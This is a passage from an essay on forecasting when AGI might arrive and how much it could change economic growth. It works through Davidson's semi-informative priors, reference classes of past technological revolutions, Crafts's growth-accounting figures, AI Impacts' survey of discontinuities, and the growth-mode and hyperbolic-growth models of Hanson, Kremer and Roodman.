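Davidson then rejected this answer because the rule gives absurd results for the early years. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and people knew this before the Dartmouth conference. A rule that starts far too optimistic will still be somewhat too optimistic after 64 failures.

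*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives a simpler example. When the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, was completed in 2003, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of its collapse within a year at 50%. Even after the building had stood for 19 years, the rule would have put the chance for the following year at 1 in 21. Knowing how rarely modern buildings collapse allows a better estimate. The rule is more reasonable for questions such as how long Christianity will last, since the main reason to expect it to last a long time is that it already has.

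The early forecasts also depend on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the chance of AGI in the first decade from 91% to 99%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposed a modification to deal with this problem. The choice of unit makes little difference to the forecast for 2036, which is about 20% either way, because by then the real failures far outnumber Laplace's two virtual observations.

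### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the Beta distribution but let the user choose where to start. His version has four inputs:

1. **The start time**, before which the lack of success says little about later chances. He mainly used 1956.
2. **The definition of a trial**, such as one calendar year.
3. **The first-trial probability**, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule makes it one half.
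4. **The number of virtual successes**, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. He preferred a number between one half and one.

To choose the fourth input, he tested how different values would change the estimate of someone who began with a 1/100 chance per year and then saw 50 years of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/600, which he thought was far too large a change, since 50 failures are not very surprising at 1/100. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/105 after 50 failures and 1/110 after 100, which he thought was too small a change. With one virtual success, it falls to 1/150 after 50 failures and 1/200 after 100.

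With one virtual success, the arithmetic is simple. Write the first-trial probability as 1/X. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(X + n). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

m / (X + n + m − 1)

For the 2036 forecast, *n* is 64 and *m* is 16. In Laplace's rule, *X* is 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%. For comparison, the table below also shows the formula's result for the first 16 years of research, before any failures.

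| First-trial probability | Virtual observations | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure greatly change the forecast from Laplace's rule. They change it much less under the first-trial probabilities that Davidson considered reasonable, from 1/1000 to 1/100, and hardly at all at 1/1000. His preferred value, 1/300, is equivalent to adding 300 virtual years of research, almost five times the 64 real years. The forecasts in the last three rows range from 1.5% to 8.9% because each row starts from a different belief in 1956.

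Davidson concluded from this that, in his framework, a forecast below about 5% for AGI soon has to come mainly from having expected, before anyone started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. This contradicts the common argument that AGI is very unlikely soon because researchers have tried for decades and failed. Those failures are better evidence against the confident view that it would be easy.

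He also tried giving a 20% initial probability to AGI being impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this gives a 6.3% chance of AGI by 2036. A more optimistic first-trial probability of 1/10 gives a lower chance, 5.9%, because it makes AGI likely long before 2020. AGI's absence by then raises the probability that it is impossible, in that case, from 20% to 67%.

### Where the first-trial probability came from

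If the prior matters this much, the forecast is only as good as the reasons for choosing it. Davidson looked for reasons in four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. From this class he drew a cautious estimate of 1/300, an optimistic one of 1/50 and a lower limit of 1/3000.
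- **High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If the method gave each of ten such projects a high chance, it would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. This suggested an upper limit of 1/100.
- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He assumed that there had been two of these in history, and gave more weight to periods of faster technological progress. This suggested an upper limit of 1/130.
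- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

He had the best data on the conjectures but considered them the least relevant. The third class comes closest to the revolutions on the lists, and he noted that it contains very few examples of comparable impact, possibly none. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

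The first class also shows how much the forecast depends on failures missing from the data. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*X* means an even chance of success within the first *X* − 1 years. A forecaster who used the median of 75 years without adjusting for those failures would set *X* to 76 and get a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's 1/300 implies a median of 299 years. He lowered his estimate partly to allow for fields that never achieved their aims, but he had to guess how many there were. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, describes the choice of reference classes as one of the parts that most affect the result.

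The choice of trial had a large effect too. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more such trials would fit into the years before 2036. These were his forecasts for AGI by 2036:

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
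|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column shows the effect of a later start time, around when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. If research before 2000 never had a real chance, its failure is weak evidence.

Starting the count earlier lowers the forecast, by an amount that depends on how much weight the early years get. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as a full trial, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 0.2%. But a year in the Bronze Age saw far less technological progress than a year in the 20th century. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amounted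 to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the forecast was about 3%.

He combined the versions into a central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He described the weights he gave to each version as intuitive.

### Whether a year of research is a trial

One objection is that the chance of success in research changes as people learn more, whereas every ticket in a lottery has the same chance. No inventor in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however long they tried, because they had no source of current and no vacuum pump. By the 1870s, several inventors were close. On this view, the chance of AGI in 1957 was zero, so there was no "first trial" whose chance anyone could estimate, and the chance in later years depended on what researchers had learned by then.

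Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and gives three replies. First, a user can choose a later start time, after the hopeless early years. Second, a user can choose a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes success nearly impossible at first and more likely later. When he adjusted such models to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years as the simple one, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Third, he argues that nobody has to believe in the trials, which are a way of expressing beliefs about how much time or effort AGI might take. He expects any other reasonable curve based on the same beliefs to change the answer by less than a factor of two.

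The last reply is fairly convincing as a defence of the mathematics. A person who finds "the chance of success in the first year" meaningless can ask instead how many years they would have thought necessary for a 50% chance of success, and get the same forecast. That question is intelligible, but it is no easier to answer from history.

The second reply works only if the forecaster ignores how far the research has progressed. Davidson's models with several achievements give similar forecasts because they leave open how many achievements remain, including the possibility that only one does. Starting from Laplace's rule, he calculates that the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement remains, 4% if two independent ones do, and 0.8% if three do. A forecaster would therefore learn more from knowing how many remain than from the whole record of failure.

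The framework also doesn't account for partial success. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. That date has passed without AGI as he defined it, so someone who applied his method mechanically would now be more sceptical than he was in 2021. AI systems became far more capable over those years, but the calculation counts each year as another failure. Davidson acknowledged this limitation. He offered his estimate as a starting point, and wrote that the more confident people are in their evidence about AI itself, the less they should rely on his estimate.

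## What changes when the cases are unlike and connected

The calculations so far treated every past revolution as an equally good guide to AI. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that this makes sense only if the forecaster regards the cases as exchangeable, meaning that their labels and order don't matter.

Suppose one of three revolutions caused lasting mass unemployment. If the three are exchangeable, the record "yes, no, no" is exactly as probable as "no, yes, no" or "no, no, yes", so only the number of yeses matters. De Finetti proved that anyone who believes this about a series that could continue forever must reason as if every case had the same unknown chance *p* of the outcome. Adding imaginary revolutions to the real ones is one way to do this.

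Whether cases are exchangeable depends on what the forecaster knows. Cases can differ greatly and still be exchangeable for a forecaster who doesn't know which differences matter. But forecasters do know something about technological revolutions, including their order. *A New Industrial Revolution*, by the economics writer Niall Kishtainy (2025), points out that the gains from computers came much faster than those from steam, and concludes that society has become better at exploiting new technologies. If so, AI's effects should resemble those of computers more than those of steam, and the cases are not exchangeable.

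We can test how much the cases have to do with one another by imagining that historians discover an archive showing that factories spread twice as fast during the Industrial Revolution as anyone had believed. Most people wouldn't change their view of how quickly farming spread thousands of years earlier, because the explanations they know for it involve crops, animals and climate, not factories. But then it's hard to see why the archive should change what we expect of AI. By contrast, learning that 20 earlier roads cost more than historians thought would change a planner's estimate for the next one.

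Two events with good separate explanations may also have a common one. Perhaps growth sped up in both cases because more people were exchanging ideas, in which case we might learn something about early farming villages from the archive. But the forecaster would need to have such a theory and some evidence for it. The thought experiment is more encouraging for cases closer together, because new documents about how factories reorganised around electric motors could reasonably change what we expect of offices reorganising around computers.

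### What more cases cannot fix

Having few cases and having unlike cases are separate problems, and a short calculation shows how much each contributes to forecast error. Suppose each revolution adds some amount to annual economic growth, and these amounts vary around a true average with standard deviation τ, which is roughly how far a typical revolution lies from the average. Assume for now that historians have measured each amount accurately.

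A forecaster who has seen *n* revolutions predicts that the next will equal their average. This can go wrong because the average of *n* cases differs from the true average, an error with variance τ²/n. It can also go wrong because the next revolution differs from the true average, with variance τ². If the cases are independent, the variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = τ² + τ²/n = τ²(1 + 1/n)

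Collecting more cases reduces τ²/n but not τ². Similarly, measuring more women in New York gives a better estimate of their average height, but it doesn't bring the next woman's height closer to that average. The typical error falls only 12%, from 1.15τ with three cases to 1.02τ with 24.

By this calculation, the dispute over whether history contains three revolutions or 24 hardly matters. But the forecaster also needs to know τ, and a few cases give very little information about it.

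### Steam, electricity and computers as three data points

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Nicholas Crafts (2001) estimated how much three general-purpose technologies added to growth. He used growth accounting, which adds up the contributions of new equipment and greater efficiency. In the late 1990s, for example, the stock of computer hardware in the United States grew by 35.9% a year and earned 1.8% of national income, so it added 35.9 × 0.018, or about 0.65 percentage points, to annual growth. Software and communications equipment added another 0.71 points, and efficiency gains in making computers and chips added 0.50.

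These are the largest contributions he found for each technology:

| Technology | Place and period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engines and railways | Britain, 1830–60 | 0.26 |
| Electricity | United States, 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Computers, software and communications | United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

The average is 1.03 points and the standard deviation, *s*, is 0.80. If the true amounts follow a normal distribution, a range with a 95% chance of containing the next revolution's contribution (a 95% prediction interval) is

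average ± 4.30 × s × √(4/3)

The √(4/3) is the √(1 + 1/n) from the earlier formula, with n = 3. The multiplier of 4.30 would be 1.96 if the forecaster knew the true spread, but estimating the spread from three cases more than doubles it. The interval therefore extends nearly five standard deviations each way, from −2.9 to +5.0 percentage points a year.

The next table shows what would happen with other numbers of cases if their average and standard deviation were the same:

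| Past cases | Standard deviations each way | 95% interval, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 | −11.4 to 13.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | −2.9 to 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −1.4 to 3.5 |
| 24 | 2.1 | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | −0.5 to 2.6 |

Adding cases helps a lot at first, mostly by showing how much revolutions vary. But going from 24 cases to an unlimited number barely narrows the interval, because the remaining width comes from real differences between revolutions.

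The lower end of the interval for three cases is hard to believe, since firms are unlikely to keep using a technology that cuts growth by almost three points a year. A statistician could rule out negative values by assuming that the logarithms of the contributions are normally distributed. The same three figures then give an interval from 0.005 to 114 points, and at the upper end the economy would more than double every year. The two assumptions give very different upper limits, and three cases are too few to show which is right.

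A less demanding forecast is more useful. Under the first assumption, the next contribution has an even chance of falling between 0.28 and 1.79 points. This is almost the same as the range of the three past cases, which agrees with the earlier result that a fourth revolution has an even chance of falling outside that range.

Direct estimates for AI fit easily within these limits. According to an announcement by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, of a talk by the economist Jonathan Haskel, the central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The historical record is consistent with that estimate, but also with no effect and with one four times as large.

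The calculation also assumed that the measurements were accurate, and they are not. About 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points came from spillovers, which are gains beyond the return on the electrical equipment itself, such as better factory layouts. The figures for steam and computers leave spillovers out. American statisticians also adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality, but nobody had done the same for steam engines. Crafts thought the computer adjustment added a little under 0.2 points to computing's contribution before 1995. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) dates steam's best years later, to 1850–70, and puts its contribution then at 0.38 points a year. Economic historians have since lowered electricity's figure to 0.37 and computing's to 1.50, and put steam's at about 0.31. These newer figures average 0.73 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 4.1.

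These figures also don't measure how much slower growth would have been without each technology. If nobody had built railways, investors would have put some of the money into something else, such as canals. Crafts makes no allowance for this, so a forecaster who treats the figures as the difference a revolution made will probably overestimate that difference.

### How much to borrow from other revolutions

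A forecaster who has some direct evidence about AI must decide how far to trust it and how far to rely on the average of past revolutions. Statisticians call the compromise partial pooling, because it pools information from the group without assuming that every member is the same. In the simplest version,

forecast = past average + w × (direct estimate − past average)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the direct estimate. If past revolutions were very alike, τ is small, *w* is close to zero and the forecast stays near the past average. The more they differed, the closer *w* gets to one and the less the forecaster should rely on the past average.

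Three cases leave τ almost unknown. For Crafts's 2001 figures, a standard 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.4 to 5.0 percentage points, even though the observed standard deviation is 0.8. To see what this does to a forecast, suppose a study of AI itself suggests that it will add 3 points a year, with a standard error of 1.5 (both invented figures), and take the past average as 1 point:

| True spread between revolutions (τ) | Weight on the direct estimate | Forecast for AI |
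|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% | 1.1 points |
| 0.8 | 22% | 1.4 points |
| 5.0 | 92% | 2.8 points |

Two people could agree about the three past revolutions and about the study of AI, and still disagree by a factor of two and a half because they differ on how much revolutions vary. The historical record can't settle this, so the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's prior for τ.

In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Andrew Gelman (2006) shows how much that prior can matter. He estimates how much the effect of coaching varied between eight schools that prepared pupils for the SAT, an American university entrance test then scored from 200 to 800. A flat prior, which treats every spread as equally likely, worked well with data from all eight schools. The data mostly supported a spread of less than 20 points.

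Gelman then kept only the first three schools. The flat prior now gave substantial probability to unrealistically large spreads, so it pooled the schools too little. With only one or two schools, it would in effect make the estimated spread infinite and prevent any pooling, whatever the results. Statisticians often chose another prior, the inverse-gamma, because it seemed neutral. But even with eight schools, it pulled the estimated spread towards zero, making the schools look more alike than the data warranted.

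Gelman recommended a flat prior on the spread between groups when there are about five or more groups. For fewer, he suggested a prior that allows a wide range of plausible spreads but makes enormous ones unlikely. For the three schools, he used one that falls off gradually beyond about 50 points, because a spread above 100 was unrealistic on such a test. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), he instead favours a half-normal prior, which makes very large spreads even less likely. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found in simulations that the family of priors Gelman had first recommended for small numbers of groups usually gave less biased estimates of the spread, while inverse-gamma priors gave narrower intervals that were about as reliable.

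It is easy to say what spread would be absurd for test scores, but much harder for technological revolutions. An economist who thinks no technology could add more than 3 percentage points to annual growth will choose a prior that keeps τ small, and then find that history supports a modest forecast for AI. Someone who takes very rapid growth seriously will choose a wider prior and find that history does little to narrow the forecast.

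### Revolutions that grew out of earlier ones

Past revolutions are also connected. Steam turbines came to drive many of the generators that supplied electricity, and computers run on electricity. If several revolutions succeeded partly for the same reason, they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would give equally good information about the average. If every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho), the formula is

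effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Actual cases | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 24 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the long list of 24 general-purpose technologies provides barely more information than Perez's five revolutions, and no list, however long, could provide more than two independent cases would. Nobody has measured the correlation for technological revolutions, and doing so would be very hard because there is only one history to study.

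Whether the connection hurts a forecast depends on whether AI shares it. Suppose all the past revolutions had similar effects partly because people, whose numbers grow slowly, did all the inventing. If this remains true with AI, the past is a better guide than it would be if the cases were independent. With five past cases and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the forecast error is 0.6τ², compared with 1.2τ² for five independent cases. If AI systems start doing much of the inventing and AI's effects are no longer correlated with those of past revolutions, the variance rises to 1.6τ².

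A forecaster can't tell from the past cases which of these situations applies. Revolutions that share a background look alike because of it, and one without that background could differ from them more than they differ from one another. A forecaster may therefore gain confidence from a consistent record when that record is least useful.

### Dropping cases and choosing features

A simple check is to leave out each case in turn and see how far the forecast moves. With Crafts's 2001 figures, the average of the three cases is 1.03 points. Without steam it rises to 1.42, without electricity it is 1.06, and without computing it falls to 0.62. So the forecast depends heavily on whether steam and computing are included, while electricity makes almost no difference.

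The same exercise tests the method on known outcomes. A forecaster who averaged steam and electricity to estimate computing's contribution would have predicted 0.62 points, a third of the 1.86 that Crafts found. Averaging electricity and computing to predict steam's contribution gives 1.42, more than five times the actual figure. The prediction is about right only for electricity, mainly because its contribution lies between the other two.

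Leaving cases out can show that a forecast relies on a single case, but it can't reveal a weakness that all the cases share. If people did all the inventing in every past revolution, that will still be true of the revolutions that remain after any one is dropped.

Forecasters can instead compare AI only with revolutions that resemble it in the ways that matter. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the invention of a new method of invention, rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. Kishtainy thinks AI is also a new method of invention, because it provides new ways of coming up with ideas. Forecasters could match on this feature, but if Kishtainy is right that industrial revolutions in general bring new methods of invention, it excludes none of them. A stricter definition might leave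 only the first Industrial Revolution, and forecasters can't estimate from a single case how much such revolutions vary.

A forecaster could instead keep all three cases and fit a line to them. Crafts's figures rise in almost equal steps from steam to electricity to computing, and extending the line gives 2.6 points for AI, well above the average of 1.03. The line fits very closely, but three points are too few for that to mean much. Even if the revolutions were exchangeable, their contributions would have a one-in-six chance of coming in rising order. World population, the number of scientists and the speed of communication also rose over the same period, and each could explain the pattern. They would give different forecasts for AI, depending on how fast each is growing now. An equation with two such features would fit three cases perfectly even if the features were unrelated to growth.

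### Smaller questions with more cases

There are very few past cases for forecasting how AI will change the world, but there are more for some parts of that question, such as whether a technology's performance improves steadily or in sudden jumps. A sudden jump would give governments and firms less time to prepare.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 trends, including ship size, the brightness of artificial light and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that was 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

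They found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the trends, and of at least a century in 15. Some of these trends had been so irregular that they couldn't be sure the jump was a real departure. That left 12 trends, or 32% of all the trends, with a clear jump of at least a century. Ten events caused these clear jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and an Egyptian pyramid.

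If the 38 trends were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share with a large, clear jump would run from about 19% to 47%, far narrower than any interval based on three revolutions. But the 38 trends come from only about 21 areas of technology, and some of the ten events are connected. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Both are among the ten. She doubts that one caused the other, and suggests that the period may have been unusually good for ambitious individuals with expensive projects. Four more of the ten have military origins, counting the modified bomber that made the first non-stop Atlantic flight.

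The larger problem is how the researchers found their cases. AI Impacts (2019) started from about 90 suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, many of them from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. The group therefore describes its figures as something like an upper bound on how often jumps occur in technological trends generally. The warning is fair, but the survey still has some use for AI, because many people also suspect that AI will progress abruptly, so it might belong in a class of suspected cases. But people who suggest AI are guessing, without the hindsight of those who suggested nuclear weapons.

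The base rate also depends on what researchers measure. This table counts jumps of at least a century, including those in irregular trends:

| What the trend measures | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker | 6 | 0 |
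| Anything else | 8 | 1 |

Someone who sees an AI test score as one feature of a product might expect a large jump, while someone who sees it as a measure of how well AI does useful work might not. Even on the second view, six trends without a jump are weak evidence, since under Laplace's rule the next trend would still have a 12.5% chance of one. The survey included two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition systems around 2012, and neither had a jump equal to even ten years of progress.

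The 32% is also the share of trends with a large, clear jump at any time in the period studied, which for some trends was thousands of years. The average rate was about one such jump per trend every thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade. The size of a jump depends on how the researchers extended the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that allowed for how growth had been accelerating.

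A forecaster who answers the smaller questions must still combine the answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 10% chance of a sudden jump in performance and a 10% chance of spreading through the economy within a few years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a jump would raise the chance of rapid spread to 50%, the chance of both is 5%. The survey doesn't cover that link, and its cases show that a jump in performance may have little economic effect. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month.

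In at least one case, knowing how the technology worked would have been more useful than the base rate. Before 1957, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must reach thousands of miles an hour, far faster than any plane of the time. Grace points out that anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted a huge jump in speed as soon as a missile could cross the Atlantic.

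## Forecasting the next growth acceleration from the earlier ones

The largest question about AI's impact is whether it will change how fast the world economy grows, and this question has the fewest past cases. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000), Robin Hanson nevertheless estimated that within a century the economy might switch to doubling about every two weeks, which would make it grow 67-million-fold in a year. He admitted that this sounds fantastic, but pointed out that an accurate forecast made before farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic.

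### Three growth modes

Hanson started from estimates of world output at 54 dates over the past two million years. He described them as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own doubling time. Before these he placed the growth of animal brains, since a human economy had to wait for an animal with a human-sized brain. This is his preferred version, from the revision of May 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings during the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
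|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 so far | About 140 times |

Electricity and computers are missing because, on this view, they only helped industrial growth continue. Hanson wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that the causes of changes in the growth rate can be counted on one hand.

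He also suggested how such a change might happen. Some part of the economy is always growing much faster than the rest, but it usually slows down once it is large enough for the rest to hold it back. Very rarely, the fast-growing part changes the rest of the economy enough to keep growing at its old speed. The number of scientific journals, for instance, was already doubling about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

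Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing it by each of the three earlier speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

These answers are close together, but there are only three, and one is based on brain size. If we treat them as a random sample with normally distributed logarithms, a 95% prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from half a week to seven weeks, which is still very narrow for a forecast about an unknown future economy.

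### Another fit to the same history

Hanson also fitted the data with a simpler formula, in which world output is the sum of several terms that each grow at a constant rate. With four terms, its average error was 1.8%, against 1.7% for his preferred version, and both have the same number of adjustable parameters. But its forecasts for the next doubling time range from 0.05 years to 4 years:

| If the next speed-up matches | Three modes (preferred) | Four terms |
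|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 2.1 weeks | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 1.3 weeks | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 2.3 weeks | 1 year or 4 years |

The two versions differ because they handle the Industrial Revolution differently. In a simple sum, a new term makes almost no difference while it is small and then takes over quickly. This suits the start of farming, but growth sped up much more gradually on the way to industry. To fit this slower change, the simple sum needs an extra term between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson found this term hard to interpret and labelled it with two question marks. The extra term splits the large speed-up from farming to industry into two smaller ones, of about 15 times and 4 times.

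His preferred version avoids the extra term by combining the old and new modes differently:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, formula. When *a* is 1, it is ordinary addition. The switch between modes is sharp when *a* is high and slow when it is near zero. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the new mode's weight is new^a / (old^a + new^a). If the new mode is a thousandth the size of the old one, its weight is 0.1% when *a* is 1, but 34% when *a* is 0.094, the value Hanson estimated for industry. A single new mode can therefore raise growth gradually over a long period.

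Both formulas therefore fit the historical data closely, but the forecast depends on the number and size of the speed-ups, which the data don't determine. This is the reference class problem again, since the forecaster must decide whether the Industrial Revolution was one case or two. If the four speed-ups in the simple sum are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the next doubling time runs from under three hours to nearly 500 years, which would be slower growth than today's.

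Hanson's forecast changed as he revised his model. In June 1998, his post *Long-Run Growth Trends* gave a doubling time between one month and four years. According to the abstract of Hanson (2000), the December version of the main paper, the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time "measured in days, not years". The later text, quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, gives roughly two weeks or less, in line with the May calculation.

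### When the next mode would arrive

Hanson's method is less definite about timing. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as brain growth did, it would end in 2072. Counting only the doublings after each mode becomes dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simple sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, because it estimated that industry would become dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost unchanged, at 6.4 years. He concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than those of speed.

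By 1900, though, industrial growth was well under way. A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in the farming era who knew the first two speed-ups and assumed that a third was coming. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the earlier speed-ups, 150 and 250, gives a new doubling time of about four to six years. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. This forecast would have been far off, but a forecaster who expected farming growth to continue would have been wrong by a factor of 60. The comparison favours the method, although the forecaster would have needed to know that a new mode was coming.

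### Growth that never stops speeding up

Other researchers doubt that there were separate modes at all. They think growth has been speeding up for thousands of years, and that farming and industry were only bumps in a long curve. The simplest version of this idea is

growth rate = s × size^B

where *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is zero, growth is steady. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. An economy that took 1,000 years over one doubling would take 500 over the next, then 250, then 125. The total never exceeds 2,000 years, so the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

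In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues applied the idea to world population. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) describes how their equation matched population almost perfectly from the Stone Age to their own time. It predicted that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Despite this close fit to the past, the equation began to fail soon after they published it, because people started having fewer children. The worldwide average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s.

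The economist Michael Kremer gave the pattern an economic explanation in a 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In his model, more people have more ideas, which everyone can copy. Better technology then produces more food, which supports more people, who have still more ideas. Kremer fitted this model to population estimates going back a million years and found a *B* of about 1. To avoid relying on a single world history, he also compared societies that had been isolated from one another, and found more technological progress in those that began with more people.

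Kremer's explanation also shows why the acceleration could stop. Once richer people choose to have fewer children, more output no longer leads to more people. AI might restore this feedback loop if it could do the work of researchers, because a richer economy could then build more AI systems. Cold Takes notes that most standard growth models imply explosive growth if machines fully automate both research and the production of goods. That argument depends on what AI can do, so it would hold even if the ancient data were worthless.

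### Roodman's model

The most careful statistical version of continuous acceleration is by David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a paper he posted to a research archive in May 2026, added chance to the formula. Roughly, in each moment

growth rate = s × size^B + δ + a random shock

Delta (δ) is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the rate at which people forget knowledge. The random shocks compound, because early luck makes the economy larger, which speeds up later growth. If history were run many times from the same start, people might invent the wheel a thousand years early in some runs and never invent it in others.

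Roodman looked for the parameter values that made the estimated history of world output since 10,000 BC most probable. He found a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by a little under half. When the model starts from output in 2019, output reaches infinity in practically all its possible futures, and in half of them it does so by 2047.

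He tried other data and assumptions:

| Data | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, with one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with much lower early output | 2050 |
| The same, with much higher early output | 2043 |
| Output since 1 million BC, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BC, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
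| Population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

The dates based on output are close together, but they don't independently confirm one another because they come from one formula and largely the same data. Using population instead of output moves the date by more than a century because population growth has slowed so much.

The starting date also greatly changes the model's estimate of how likely takeoff was. When Roodman began a million years ago and used yearly figures after 1950, the model implied a 97.8% chance that humanity would never take off. When he began in 10,000 BC and used one figure per decade after 1950, it implied that takeoff was almost certain. He mildly preferred the later start, partly because the development of language may have changed how people built up technology.

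Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He notes that the model leaves out natural resources and people's decisions about how much to invest, among other things. When he let economic activity use up resources in one simulation, output collapsed instead of exploding. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in either direction, than the last two centuries suggest, and he names AI as the most plausible cause of a large increase in output.

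He also reports that the model gave too little chance to growth as fast as that of the 19th century, and that since 1960 growth has fallen further and further behind its forecasts. If the random shocks were independent, long runs of errors in the same direction would be unlikely. These errors weaken the forecast for 2047 in particular, because the latest run is still going on and is toward slower growth.

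### Guesses about the ancient world

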